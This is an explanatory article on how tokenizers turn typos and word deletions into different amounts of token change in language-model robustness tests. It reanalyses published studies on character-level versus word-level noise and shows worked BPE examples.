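# Tokenizer artifacts in robustness tests of language-model outputs: why character-level and token-level noise are reported separately

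## What happens to a text's tokens when a character or a word is changed?

A robustness test of a language model deliberately damages a text, with typos, missing words or words in the wrong order, and measures how far a score falls. The score can be the model's accuracy on exam questions, the quality of a translation, or the success of a second model that works from the first one's written report. Testers use the size of the fall to judge how well a model copes with messy text, or how much a result depends on a passage's exact wording. A tokenizer artifact is the part of the fall caused by the way software cuts the damaged text into units before the model receives it.

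A language model processes text as tokens, which are items in its fixed vocabulary. A token may be a word, a piece of a word, a single character or a single byte (the eight-bit unit in which computers store text). A fixed procedure called the tokenizer turns a text into a sequence of tokens. Each token has a numeric ID, which the model uses to look up a vector, a list of values learned in training. The model then computes with these vectors, and the token's spelling plays no direct part.

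Texts with the same letters can start from quite different vectors when they are split into different tokens. Chai, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tokenization Falling Short*, combined the vectors for "assign" and "ment" and found that the result had a cosine similarity of only 0.21 with the vector for "assignment". Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For "im" and "port" against "import" it was 0.13. These figures describe only the lookup table of token vectors. Later layers of a model can still combine the pieces, but how much processing that takes depends on which tokens a text produces.

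A one-letter typo can break a word into several unfamiliar tokens, while deleting a whole word often removes only one token. A test that pools typos and missing words therefore mixes the tokenizer's effects with whatever the test was meant to measure, so the two are reported separately.

### Byte-pair encoding and its relatives

The most common type of tokenizer is byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-2 through GPT-4o, three generations of Llama, Gemma and the first two versions of Claude among the models that use it. BPE began in 1994 as a data compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and handled rare or new words poorly.

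BPE learns its vocabulary once, from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters (or bytes), counts all pairs of adjacent symbols, and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol wherever the pair occurs. It adds the new symbol to the vocabulary and the merge to the end of a list, then counts again. It stops after a number of merges that the designer chose in advance, so the vocabulary size is the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges.

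Sennrich and colleagues give a tiny sample in which "low" occurs five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. No pair occurs more often than e+s, which occurs nine times, so the program merges it first. It then merges es+t and est with the end-of-word marker, which also occur nine times each, followed by l+o and lo+w, which occur seven times each. After these five merges, the program has built the common ending "est" and the common word "low" without using any rules of grammar.

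To tokenize a new text, the program splits each word into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them, until none fits. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) shows how this builds the word "unrelated" in eight merges: r+e, a+t, e+d, u+n, at+ed, re+l, rel+ated and finally un+related. Each longer token can form only after the shorter tokens it combines. Frequent words usually merge into a single token, while rare words remain split into several.

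Most tokenizers also split the text at spaces and punctuation before applying any merges, and no merge can cross these boundaries. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "New York", which cannot become a single token under this rule, even though the pair is common. The rule is useful in noise tests because a misspelling inside a word changes only that word's tokens, unless the edit involves a space or punctuation mark.

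Other tokenizers differ in how they build the vocabulary, how they apply it, or both. WordPiece, the tokenizer of Google's BERT, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it prefers pairs whose parts are common together and uncommon apart, as *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) explains. It splits a word by repeatedly taking the longest vocabulary item that matches the start of what remains. The unigram method, available in the SentencePiece software, starts with far too many pieces and removes the least useful ones, according to the survey *Between words and characters* (2021). It then chooses the split whose tokens have the highest product of probabilities, a rule Kudo introduced in *Subword Regularization* (2018). Byte-level tokenizers learn no vocabulary; the model in *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) reads the raw bytes of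 the text. Byte-level BPE, used in GPT-2 and many later models, starts from bytes but merges them into a learned vocabulary, like any other BPE.

### "doctor" and "doctro"

A list of five merges is enough to show what a typo does. Suppose that a BPE tokenizer has learned, in this order, o+r, t+or, d+o, do+c and doc+tor. The word "doctor" starts as six letters:

- d, o, c, t, o, r
- o+r gives d, o, c, t, or
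- t+or gives d, o, c, tor
- d+o gives do, c, tor
- do+c gives doc, tor
- doc+tor gives doctor

Suppose someone types "doctro". The first merge fails because no o is followed by r. Without "or" there can be no "tor", so the second merge fails too. The third and fourth merges produce "doc". The fifth fails because it needs "tor". The result is four tokens: doc, t, r, o. All six letters are still there and a human reader can still read the word easily, but the single token that stood for "doctor" is gone, and none of the four new tokens resembles it in the lookup table.

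Token-edit distance measures how much the token sequence changes. It is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the clean sequence into the noisy one (the Levenshtein distance, with tokens in place of letters). Changing the single token "doctor" to the four tokens "doc", "t", "r" and "o" takes one replacement and three insertions, so the distance is 4. Deleting the word or replacing it with a single-token synonym gives a distance of 1.

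Other small edits to the same word, under the same five merges, give other results:

| Edit | Tokens afterwards | Token-edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| swap two letters: "doctro" | doc, t, r, o | 4 |
| replace a letter: "doctar" | doc, t, a, r | 4 |
| drop a letter: "docor" | doc, or | 2 |
| double the last letter: "doctorr" | doctor, r | 1 |
| capitalize: "Doctor" | D, o, c, tor | 4 |
| delete the word | none | 1 |
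| substitute a one-token synonym | one other token | 1 |

The number of tokens a typo changes depends on which merges it blocks. Doubling the last letter blocks none, so it changes the same number of tokens as deleting the word. A real merge list is far longer than this one, with tens of thousands of entries or more. It would probably contain short pairs such as r+o, so "doctro" would split into fewer pieces. It might well also include "Doctor" as a single token, in which case capitalizing the word would change only one token. The toy example shows the direction of the effect but not its average size.

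To compare texts of different lengths, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, divide the distance by the length of the clean sequence. If τ(x) stands for the token sequence of a text x, and |τ(x)| for its length, the normalized distance between a clean text x and a noisy text x′ is

D(x, x′) = Levenshtein(τ(x), τ(x′)) / |τ(x)|

In a sentence of ten tokens that contains "doctor", the typo then scores 0.4 and the deletion 0.1.

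The gap depends on the tokenizer. Under a byte-level tokenizer every English letter is one token, so "doctro" differs from "doctor" by two replacements, while deleting the word takes six deletions, or seven with its space. The typo is now the smaller edit, the reverse of the order under BPE, although the text is the same. WordPiece behaves more like BPE here, although it applies no merges when it tokenizes. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) uses an artificial vocabulary in which "abcdx" is one token. Changing the last letter to z splits the word into the four tokens a, b, c and dz.

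The same vocabulary also exposes a weakness of token-edit distance. Deleting the last letter of "abcdx" leaves "abcd", which matches no complete sequence of vocabulary items, so WordPiece maps the entire word to a single token that means "unknown". The token-edit distance is 1, the lowest possible for any change, although the model now has no information about the word. Token-edit distance counts how many tokens changed, not how much meaning was lost, so deleting "not" counts the same as deleting "the".

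### One text, many token sequences

After the five merges, the vocabulary contains "doctor", "doc", "tor", "do" and "or", as well as the single letters. These tokens can spell "doctor" in ten ways: as one token, or as any of three ways to spell "doc" followed by any of three ways to spell "tor". The tokenizer always returns the same one of these sequences, which is called the text's canonical tokenization.

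The number of token sequences that spell a text grows exponentially with the text's length. Kudo lists five for "Hello World", each three to six tokens long, and notes that a translation model treats them as completely different inputs. A model is usually trained only on canonical sequences, the ones its tokenizer produces by default. Vieira and colleagues observe that it still gives every noncanonical sequence some small probability, because its output layer never produces an exact zero.

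Retokenization means giving the model another valid token sequence for exactly the same text, such as doc, tor in place of doctor. Re-segmentation is the change of token boundaries that follows when an edited text goes through the tokenizer again. For example, when "doctor" is misspelled as "doctro", the tokenizer produces doc, t, r, o, which is the canonical tokenization of the misspelled word. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) contrasts retokenization with paraphrases and synonyms, which alter the text and so mix the effect of new boundaries with the effect of new wording. Experiments with typos have the same problem, and retokenization can separate the two effects.

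### Naming noise by its unit

The usual names for kinds of noise refer to the unit on which the tester defines the edit:

- Character-level noise consists of edits on single characters, such as typos, swapped letters and scanning errors.
- Word-level noise consists of edits on whole words separated by spaces, such as deletion, reordering or synonym replacement.
- Token-level noise consists of edits on the tokens of a named tokenizer, such as replacing or shuffling them.

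Whatever level an edit is made at, its effects can be counted in characters, words and tokens. For example, substituting a letter is a character-level edit that changes one character, one word and usually several tokens. The table gives the typical effects of common operations under a subword tokenizer such as BPE.

| Operation | Unit of the edit | Effect on characters | Effect on words | Effect on tokens |
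|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter substitution | character | one changes | one misspelling | the word usually breaks into several tokens |
| Letter deletion | character | one fewer | one misspelling | the word usually breaks up, sometimes into few pieces |
| Keyboard typo (a neighbouring key) | character | one changes | one misspelling | like substitution; a very common typo may have its own token |
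| Case change | character | one or more change form | same word | one different token if the vocabulary has that form, otherwise several |
| Missing space | character | one fewer | two words fuse | boundaries can move in both words |
| Word deletion | word | all letters of the word go | one fewer | the word's tokens go, the rest stay |
| Synonym | word | most letters of the word change | one changes | often one for one; more if the synonym is rare |
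| Word swap | word | same letters, new positions | two trade places | mostly the same tokens in a new order |
| Token replacement | token | anything from one character to a long word | a word may change, split or fuse with the next | one changes in the list; others may follow once it becomes text |
| Token shuffle | token | same characters, new positions | words of several tokens can come apart | same tokens in a new order, until the list becomes text |
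| Retokenization | token | none | none | new boundaries, usually more tokens |

A change in spacing can alter the tokens of the words around it. Many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows, so "hello" at the start of a line and "hello" after a space are different tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (number of days). After a single spacing error, the tokenizer of Google's multilingual BERT produces gün, s, ay, ısı, and that of Meta's Llama 3.2 produces gü, ns, ay, ısı. Software that deletes a word usually tidies up the white space as well, so Tao and colleagues compare each noisy text with a clean text that has been tidied in the same way. Otherwise, part of the measured difference would come from the spaces.

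Some character edits don't change the tokens. Tokenizers often normalize text before splitting it, and the tokenizer for XGLM, a multilingual model, converts decorative Unicode letters to plain ones. A sentence written in decorative letters can therefore produce the same tokens as the plain sentence in XGLM, while most other tokenizers break it into fragments. Other edits are invisible to readers but can change the tokens. A Cyrillic "а" looks identical to a Latin "a" on screen, but the tokenizer treats it as a different character.

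Testers also have to state the unit for the noise rate, which is the share of units they corrupt. Tao and colleagues apply one rate to characters in some tests and to words in others. At a rate of 10 percent, word deletion removes one word in ten. Character noise at the same rate changes each letter independently, so a six-letter word stays intact with probability 0.9 to the sixth power, about 0.53, and about 47 percent of six-letter words end up with at least one wrong letter. Even before tokenization, character noise damages nearly five times as many words of that length as word deletion does.

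### The same label for different tests

Papers use the labels "character-level" and "token-level" differently. Chai and colleagues ran one of the early studies comparing the two kinds of noise on large language models. They corrupted the questions, but not the answers, in four benchmarks: MMLU (14,042 multiple-choice exam questions), TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions), GSM8K (1,319 school arithmetic problems) and HumanEval (164 programming tasks). They tested two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B on all four, and GPT-4 Turbo on GSM8K and HumanEval. The scores, published in November 2024, are too old to be a good guide to current models, but the design is still a useful reference because it specifies what happens to characters and what happens to tokens.

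Each test worked in windows of two, three or five characters or tokens. For character-level shuffling, the program permuted the letters in a window with a probability of 50 percent, stayed within word boundaries, and left spaces and punctuation in place. For character-level noise, it inserted, deleted or replaced characters with a probability of 10 percent each, regardless of word boundaries. For the token-level versions, it split each question into tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test, then applied the same shuffling or noise to the tokens, ignoring word boundaries in both cases. It drew replacement tokens at random from the whole vocabulary.

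The models generally did better with shuffled tokens than with shuffled or noisy characters, and Chai and colleagues concluded that language models are more sensitive to variation at the character level. The direction of the difference is plausible, given how a typo changes BPE tokenization, but its size is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, every model family has its own tokenizer, so in the token-level tests Llama and Mistral received differently damaged versions of the same question. Second, the noise rates seem to apply to windows rather than to single characters or tokens. In the printed example of token noise with windows of three, a 38-token question has five edits, or 13 percent, whereas a combined rate of 30 percent per token would produce about eleven. If the program worked this way, larger windows meant less noise. Chai and colleagues found that performance under noise held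 steady or improved as the windows grew, and they attributed this to the greater coherence of longer stretches of text, but fewer edits would explain it at least as well.

They also use "subword-level" as another name for their token edits. Tao and colleagues use "sub-word" for edits smaller than a word, such as letter substitutions, deletions and swaps, so the same term covers one paper's token-level tests and the other's character-level tests. Other papers use "token-level" for deleting or replacing whole words, on the grounds that a common word is usually one token. That is often true of English, but less often of Turkish or of text full of names and technical terms. Altıntaş and colleagues sort their tests by origin, under headings such as keyboard input, spelling, style and noise, where "noise" includes typos, spacing errors and scanning errors. To compare results across papers, a reader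 has to check which edits each test made, not just its label.

### When edited tokens become text again

Token-level noise has a complication that character-level and word-level noise lack. The tester edits a list of tokens, but if that list is converted to text before it reaches the model, the model's tokenizer processes the text again and may produce different tokens.

The misspelling "doctro" has four tokens: doc, t, r, o. If a token shuffle swaps the last two, the sequence becomes doc, t, o, r, which still has four tokens, with two out of place. Written out, however, it is the correctly spelled "doctor", which the tokenizer turns into one token. Token sequences in real vocabularies can also change when they are written out and tokenized again. Vieira and colleagues show that the GPT-2 tokens Th and ing, written out as "Thing", come back as T and hing.

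In what they call the round-trip test, a tester decodes the token list into text and tokenizes that text again. The list is canonical if the same list returns. They also proved that a BPE token sequence is canonical exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is canonical on its own. So if the original sequence was canonical, a tester who replaces one token needs to check only the pairs it forms with its left and right neighbours. Tokens that stand for a whole word and include its leading space will mostly pass, because no merge crosses the border in front of them. Fragments from the middle of words are much more likely to merge with their new neighbours.

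A random draw from the vocabulary can also pick a token that no text produces. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, describe such unreachable tokens, which typically result from configuration errors or from conflicts between learned tokens and ones developers added by hand. They list separately the tokens that contain only some of a character's bytes and cannot be decoded into readable text on their own. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) tests for unreachable tokens formally by counting every token t for which tokenize(t) ≠ [t]. The count depends on settings such as a rule in Llama 3 and some other models that skips the merges when a whole word matches a vocabulary item, because certain tokens can appear only through that rule.

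Token-level noise can therefore mean two different experiments. If the tester passes the edited IDs straight to the model, the model receives the intended tokens, but some are probably in combinations that never occurred in training. If the tester passes text, all combinations are canonical, but the number of changed tokens may differ from the number the tester recorded. Users of closed models can generally pass only text, as the research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* notes, because the provider's software does the tokenizing. In the study by Chai and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo must have received its shuffled tokens as text.

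### Noise in a model's output

Testers also damage the text a model produces, not only its input as in the examples so far. A text-based readout is text that a model writes and someone treats as evidence about something, such as an explanation of the model's own internal state. The reader is the model or program that takes the readout as input and produces the score. In natural language autoencoders, for example, one model describes an internal state in words and a second model tries to reconstruct the state from the description. A tester can find out how much the score depends on the wording by misspelling the readout, deleting words from it or reordering it, and then running the reader again.

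The text is changed after the model has finished writing it, so that model's tokenizer has no influence on what the misspelling does. Only the reader's tokenizer determines whether "doctro" becomes two tokens or four. Altıntaş and colleagues illustrate this variation with a figure in which the tokenizers of Gemma 2, GPT-2, TokenMonster and XGLM split misspelled and badly scanned versions of "doctor" differently. The same damaged explanation can disturb one reader mildly and another severely. If the reader is a simple program that searches for a keyword, it may not use a subword tokenizer at all, and "doctro" just fails to match.

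Even when the same model writes and reads a text, the tokens can differ. Models do not always write in canonical tokens, the ones the tokenizer produces from the text, and *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* collects evidence that they deviate more often as an output gets longer. A model that continues its own output reads the tokens as it wrote them, but if the output is saved as text and read back, the tokenizer replaces them with the canonical ones. A tester who adds noise to a saved readout and compares the result with the score of the original should therefore give the reader the clean version as text too. Otherwise the tokens may differ between the two conditions in places the tester didn't change.

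## How much more does a typo disturb a model's input than a word edit?

Replacing a random 10 percent of a text's letters changes its token sequence six to ten times as much as deleting a random 10 percent of its words. Tao and two colleagues at Amazon published these measurements for five tokenizers in August 2026. Most of the difference arises because corrupting one letter in ten damages nearly four times as many words as deleting one word in ten. Per damaged word, a misspelling changes only about twice as many tokens as a deletion.

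Tao and colleagues found that, as noise increases, different models lose quality at nearly the same rate under word deletion but at different rates under character noise. They counted tokens to explain this difference, which they attribute to tokenizers. The finding is well supported, at least for one of the two kinds of model they tested, but the explanation has weaker support.

### What the study measured

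Nine of the models are small sentence-embedding models, with 23 million to 335 million parameters. They turn each sentence into one vector, for comparing the meanings of sentences. The other 18 are decoder-only language models, which write text by predicting one token at a time. They come from nine families, including GPT-2, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, and have 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. None is close to the strongest models of late 2026.

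For the embedding models, the main score comes from STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. It is the Spearman correlation between those ratings and the cosine similarities of the vectors, and it equals 1 when both put the pairs in the same order. For the language models, Tao and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from five datasets and compared the model's next-token probabilities after the clean sentence and after the noisy one. The score is 1 − JS, where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. JS is 0 when they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they don't overlap.

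They raised the noise rate from 0 to 0.5 in 13 levels. Character noise replaces characters with random ones, and word dropout deletes whole words. Other tests used typos from neighbouring keys and typical scanning errors. For each model they divided the noisy score q(ε) by the clean score q(0) and fitted a curve:

q(ε) / q(0) = A · exp(−kε) + (1 − A)

Here ε is the noise rate, and the decay rate k sets how fast the score falls. 1 − A is the part of the score that remains however much noise the tester adds. With A = 1 and k = 1.5, a model keeps 86 percent of its score at a noise rate of 0.1 and 64 percent at 0.3.

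The curve fits well, but the embedding models kept 87 to 89 percent of their scores when one word in ten was deleted, slightly more than it predicts. Tao and colleagues also fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(kε)^β), and found β = 1.18 for word deletion. A β above 1 means that scores fall slowly at first and then faster, which also fits the scores better. Tao and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as the first missing words doing the most damage.

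Three measures show how closely the models agree:

- The decay rate k, with a confidence interval for each model. Tao and colleagues say that models share a response if one value of k lies inside all their intervals.
- The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation across models divided by their mean. They compute it at every noise rate above zero and average the results.
- The intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in responses to noise that depends on which model is responding. It is near 0 if the models are interchangeable and near 1 if each responds in its own way. They calculate it from single sentences or sentence pairs, so that it doesn't depend on the size of the benchmark.

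### Models agree about missing words

| Models | Measure | Word deletion | Character noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 embedding models | decay rate k | 1.41 to 1.57 | 5.68 to 8.70 |
| 9 embedding models | CV | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| 9 embedding models | ICC | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 18 language models | CV | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| 18 language models | ICC | 0.007 | 0.046 |

A decay rate of about 1.5 fits all nine embedding models under word deletion, but no single rate fits them all under character noise. The same pattern appeared when the models searched for scientific documents with a misspelled query.

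Character noise also does more damage overall, but that alone doesn't seem to explain why scores vary more between models under it. The variation was larger even when the damage was comparable. With 30 percent of the words deleted, the nine models kept 63 to 65 percent of their clean scores, a spread of 2 points. With 10 percent of the characters replaced, they kept 51 to 63 percent, a spread of 12 points.

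Still, the sixfold difference between 2.2 and 14.2 percent overstates the contrast. On an exponential curve, the relative gap between two models is roughly the difference in their decay rates multiplied by the noise rate, so it widens when all models decline faster. Comparing the decay rates directly avoids this. They vary by 4.3 percent under word deletion and 13.1 percent under character noise, a threefold difference. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 2.2 to 5.0 and 5.3 to 17.7, are close but do not overlap.

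The gap between word deletion and character noise is smaller for language models. Their CVs are not comparable with those of the embedding models, because 1 − JS never falls below about 0.31, which compresses the curves. Tao and colleagues therefore divided each model's divergence by the level at which it stops rising. On that scale, the CV was 5.7 percent for word deletion and 7.0 percent for character noise, the same order as for the embedding models. They could also predict a language model's response to character noise from the average of the others, with a mean error of 3.5 percent.

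Among the embedding models, other kinds of noise also behaved as expected, with a lower CV for word edits than for character errors. The CV was 1.0 percent for swapped words and 3.3 percent for synonyms, compared with 10.2 percent for scanning errors, 11.4 percent for keyboard typos and about 20 percent for swapped letters. In a group of eight language models, the structured character errors gave a CV of 4.6 to 5.5 percent, close to the figure for random letters.

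The models' agreement under word deletion comes from training rather than architecture. Tao and colleagues tested eight older encoders, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and found decay rates between 2.1 and 9.7. They then gave all eight the same short contrastive training, which teaches a model to place sentences with related meanings close together. The decay rates afterwards were between 1.41 and 1.57, the same range as for the nine finished embedding models. The CV fell from 14.3 to 2.8 percent under word deletion, but only from 29.7 to 13.0 percent under character noise, so the trained models still disagreed much more about misspelled words than about deleted ones.

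### Two sources of the token gap

Tao and colleagues report that character noise causes 4 to 10 times the token-edit distance of word deletion at the same rate. In places they wrongly describe this as the effect of a single character substitution. The difference is much smaller for single edits. One character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one word deletion changes 1.0 to 1.7, so the ratio per edit is between 1.6 and 3.7, depending on which figures belong to the same tokenizer.

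The rest of the gap comes from the number of words each kind of noise damages. At a letter error rate of ε, a word of L letters has at least one wrong letter with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^L. For a five-letter word and a rate of 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent.

| Noise rate | Five-letter words with a wrong letter | Words deleted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 23% | 5% | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 41% | 10% | 4.1 |
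| 0.2 | 67% | 20% | 3.4 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 30% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 50% | 1.9 |

Real text mixes short and long words. In *English Letter Frequency Counts*, Peter Norvig counted 743 billion words from scanned books and found an average length of 4.79 letters. If we apply the formula to each word length in his table and weight the results by frequency, 37 percent of words have at least one wrong letter at a rate of 0.1. That is slightly below the figure for a five-letter word because many English words have only two or three letters.

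So at a rate of 0.1, character noise damages about 3.7 times as many words. If the remaining difference is the number of tokens changed per damaged word, then dividing the measured ratios by 3.7 should give numbers between 1.6 and 3.7. It does so for all five tokenizers:

| Tokenizer | Distance, word deletion | Distance, character noise | Ratio | Ratio divided by 3.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece (MiniLM, BGE) | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
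| SentencePiece (GTR-T5) | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 | 2.6 |
| BPE (GPT-2) | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| BPE (Qwen2.5) | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| BPE (Llama) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 | 1.8 |

The distances are normalized token-edit distances, and the first four columns come from the paper. The number of damaged words is the larger factor for every tokenizer. The split is approximate because a word with two wrong letters counts as one damaged word but may lose more tokens than a word with one wrong letter. The definition of character noise also doesn't exclude spaces, and replacing a space joins two words.

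The calculation also accounts for the ratio's fall towards 4 at high noise rates, which Tao and colleagues attribute to word deletion removing several words at once. At a rate of 0.5, nearly every word already contains a wrong letter, so character noise can damage only 1.9 times as many words as deletion. Multiplying this by about two, for the extra tokens per word, gives roughly 4.

A result such as "10 percent character noise hurts more than 10 percent word noise" therefore compares different amounts of disturbance to the input. The tokenizer contributes the smaller factor in that difference, about two, but it is the factor that varies between tokenizers.

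### Does the tokenizer drive the models apart?

A typo can affect models differently because their tokenizers split the misspelled word in different places. If that explains the disagreement, models with the same tokenizer should respond alike, and Tao and colleagues report that they do. Under character noise, the CV was 14.2 percent across all nine embedding models, but 8.6 percent within a group that uses BERT's WordPiece tokenizer and 5.6 percent within a group that uses MiniLM's.

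However, those two groups have practically the same vocabulary. *MiniLM* (2020) describes models trained to imitate uncased BERT, with a WordPiece vocabulary of 30,522 items. *MPNet* (2020) also uses BERT's subword dictionary. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, started the two E5 models from uncased BERT checkpoints, and Nussbaum, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Nomic Embed*, used BERT's uncased tokenizer for the first version of the Nomic model. Tao and colleagues also list MiniLM and BGE under one tokenizer. So GTR-T5 is the only one of the nine models with a clearly different vocabulary.

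The eight models other than GTR-T5 should split a typo into the same or nearly the same tokens, yet their decay rates under character noise range from 6.54 to 8.70. Leaving out GTR-T5 lowers the variation in decay rates from 13.1 to 9.3 percent, which is still about twice the 4.3 percent for word deletion. So a different tokenizer adds to the disagreement between models but doesn't account for most of it. The low figure for the MiniLM group may be due as much to its models being closely related as to their tokenizer.

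The language models allow a stricter comparison, which Tao and colleagues do not make. Seven of the 18 are Qwen2.5 models, which all share one vocabulary according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). At a character noise rate of 0.1, the JS divergence of these seven ranges from 0.266 to 0.363, compared with 0.241 to 0.363 for all 18. The CV of 1 − JS is about 5 percent in both groups, so the Qwen2.5 models vary about as much as the full set even though they share a tokenizer. The 7-billion-parameter base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same size and tokenizer, but their JS divergences are 0.266 and 0.318.

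A weaker version of the explanation fits these numbers better. A typo replaces a familiar token with fragments that seldom occur together, and models may differ in how well they have learned to handle such fragments, even when they all receive the same ones. The tokenizer would then make disagreement possible, and each model's training would determine its size.

Another test used an encoder without subword tokens. The encoder in *CANINE* (2021) takes in single characters and condenses the sequence before its main layers, so a replaced letter changes only one input unit. Tao and colleagues trained CANINE and three subword encoders with the same contrastive recipe. At a character noise rate of 0.1, CANINE kept 70 percent of its clean score, while the subword encoders kept 49 to 55 percent. Under word deletion, all four kept 85 to 90 percent.

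The subword encoders lost 47 percent of their scores on average, while CANINE, which doesn't use subword tokens, lost 30 percent, or about a third less. This is the best evidence in the study that subword tokens make typos more harmful. CANINE's remaining loss may be due to misspelled words being harder to recognize in any form and character noise damaging so many of them. The estimate is rough because CANINE also differs from the other encoders in architecture and pretraining, and it is only one model.

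Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, which compares BERT with PIXEL, a model that receives text as an image cut into small patches. They fine-tuned both on clean text and then added simulated typing errors. At a typo rate of 40 percent, BERT's input had about 30 percent more tokens, while PIXEL's had about 1 percent fewer patches. BERT lost 20.4 percent of its clean accuracy on movie-review sentiment and 23.7 percent on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. PIXEL lost 3.5 and 7.2 percent. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in more than their input. PIXEL is also less accurate on clean English text, so it has less accuracy to lose.

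In their last test, Tao and colleagues kept the share of corrupted characters fixed but grouped them into blocks. As the blocks grew from 1 character to 12, the token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36 and the CV of the embedding models fell from 14.3 to 5.6 percent. They treat block size as a way to control how much the tokens break up.

Changing the block length also changes how many words are damaged. In a text of five-letter words separated by spaces, a block of 12 characters touches 2.7 words on average. At a rate of 0.1, the text has one such block for every 20 words, so about 13 percent of words are damaged, compared with 41 percent when the errors are scattered. Long blocks also destroy whole words, much as deletion does. The experiment shows that models agree more when the damage is concentrated in fewer words, but it can't separate the effect of breaking tokens from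 the effect of hitting more words.

### Equal token distance, unequal damage

Token-edit distance does not predict damage by itself. Tao and colleagues found that at equal token distance, a word edit moves a sentence's representation about three times as far as a character edit. They give no detailed figures for this result, but their other data support it. At a decay rate of 1.5, deleting 37 to 41 percent of the words would leave an embedding model with 54 to 57 percent of its score. Character noise at a rate of 0.1 damages about that many words, and it left the nine models with 51 to 63 percent of their scores. A misspelled word therefore lowered the score about as much as a missing one, although it changed two to three times as many tokens.

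This may be because the fragments of a misspelled word still carry some information about it, whereas a deletion leaves none. Language models seem to benefit even more from these fragments. Tao and colleagues measured an average JS divergence of 0.30 for character noise and 0.17 for word deletion at a rate of 0.1. Character noise produced more than six times the token-edit distance of word deletion but shifted the output less than twice as far.

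CANINE shows the opposite pattern. Its tokens are single characters, so replacing 10 percent of the characters produces about the same token-edit distance as deleting 10 percent of the words, since a deletion counts every letter of the word. Yet CANINE lost 30 percent of its score when characters were replaced and 10 to 15 percent when words were deleted. Token-edit distance therefore measures how much a model's input changes, but a tester can't use it to convert one kind of noise into the other.

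*Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) gives mixed evidence on whether a typo does more harm than a word edit. In a two-dimensional plot of sentence embeddings, most sentences with an edited word stayed near the clean sentence, while many with an edited letter landed farther away. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to edits that break a token, which fits the observation by Altıntaş and colleagues that typos most affect tokenizers with whole-word tokens. But when they tested Llama-2-7B on questions about tweets, deleting letters and deleting words did similar harm. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 68.1 on clean text, 51.6 with deleted letters and 56.1 with deleted words. With each of five other training methods, the two noisy scores were within two points of each other, and in two cases the score was higher with deleted letters.

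Accuracy also depends on the type of typo. Cohen and colleagues also trained a model to classify the relation between two words. Its accuracy was 89.8 percent on clean pairs, 68.5 percent with a doubled letter, 60.7 percent with a deleted letter and 56.8 percent with two letters swapped. That order fits the example in which "doctorr" keeps the token "doctor" and "doctro" loses it. Pooling all typos under one label hides differences this large.

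### Training on noisy text

Models can learn to cope with typos, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine how they respond to character noise. Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT with the same contrastive method, but for one copy they replaced half of the sentence pairs with pairs of a clean sentence and its misspelled version. This lowered the decay rate under character noise from 8.4 to 6.2 and raised the share of the score retained at a noise rate of 0.1 from 52 to 59 percent. It helped only against character noise. Training on a mixture of misspelled words, missing words and keyboard typos lowered the decay rate to 5.8 and preserved robustness to missing words.

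In language models, by contrast, training on character noise cut the average JS divergence under character noise from 0.30 to 0.17, but training on word noise cut it by just as much. Neither made much difference under word deletion, where the divergence fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The models also became less alike, with the CV under character noise rising from 4.9 to about 12 percent, so one noise-trained model's response to typos is less useful for predicting another's.

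The benefit for actual tasks was uneven. When 30 percent of characters were replaced, noise training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 55 to 74 percent on movie-review sentiment and from 61 to 66 percent on news classification. On clean text, the model's accuracy stayed the same on movie reviews but fell from 76 to 72 percent on news, although Tao and colleagues describe clean-text accuracy as essentially unchanged.

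### English text and human-written inputs

All the texts were in English, and both parts of the token gap depend on the language. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) gives average word lengths of 4.87 characters for English, 5.44 for Czech and 4.03 for Arabic. The same character noise rate would therefore damage a larger share of the words in Czech than in English, and a smaller share in Arabic. The number of tokens a typo changes depends on how well the tokenizer's vocabulary covers the language, an effect Tao and colleagues did not test.

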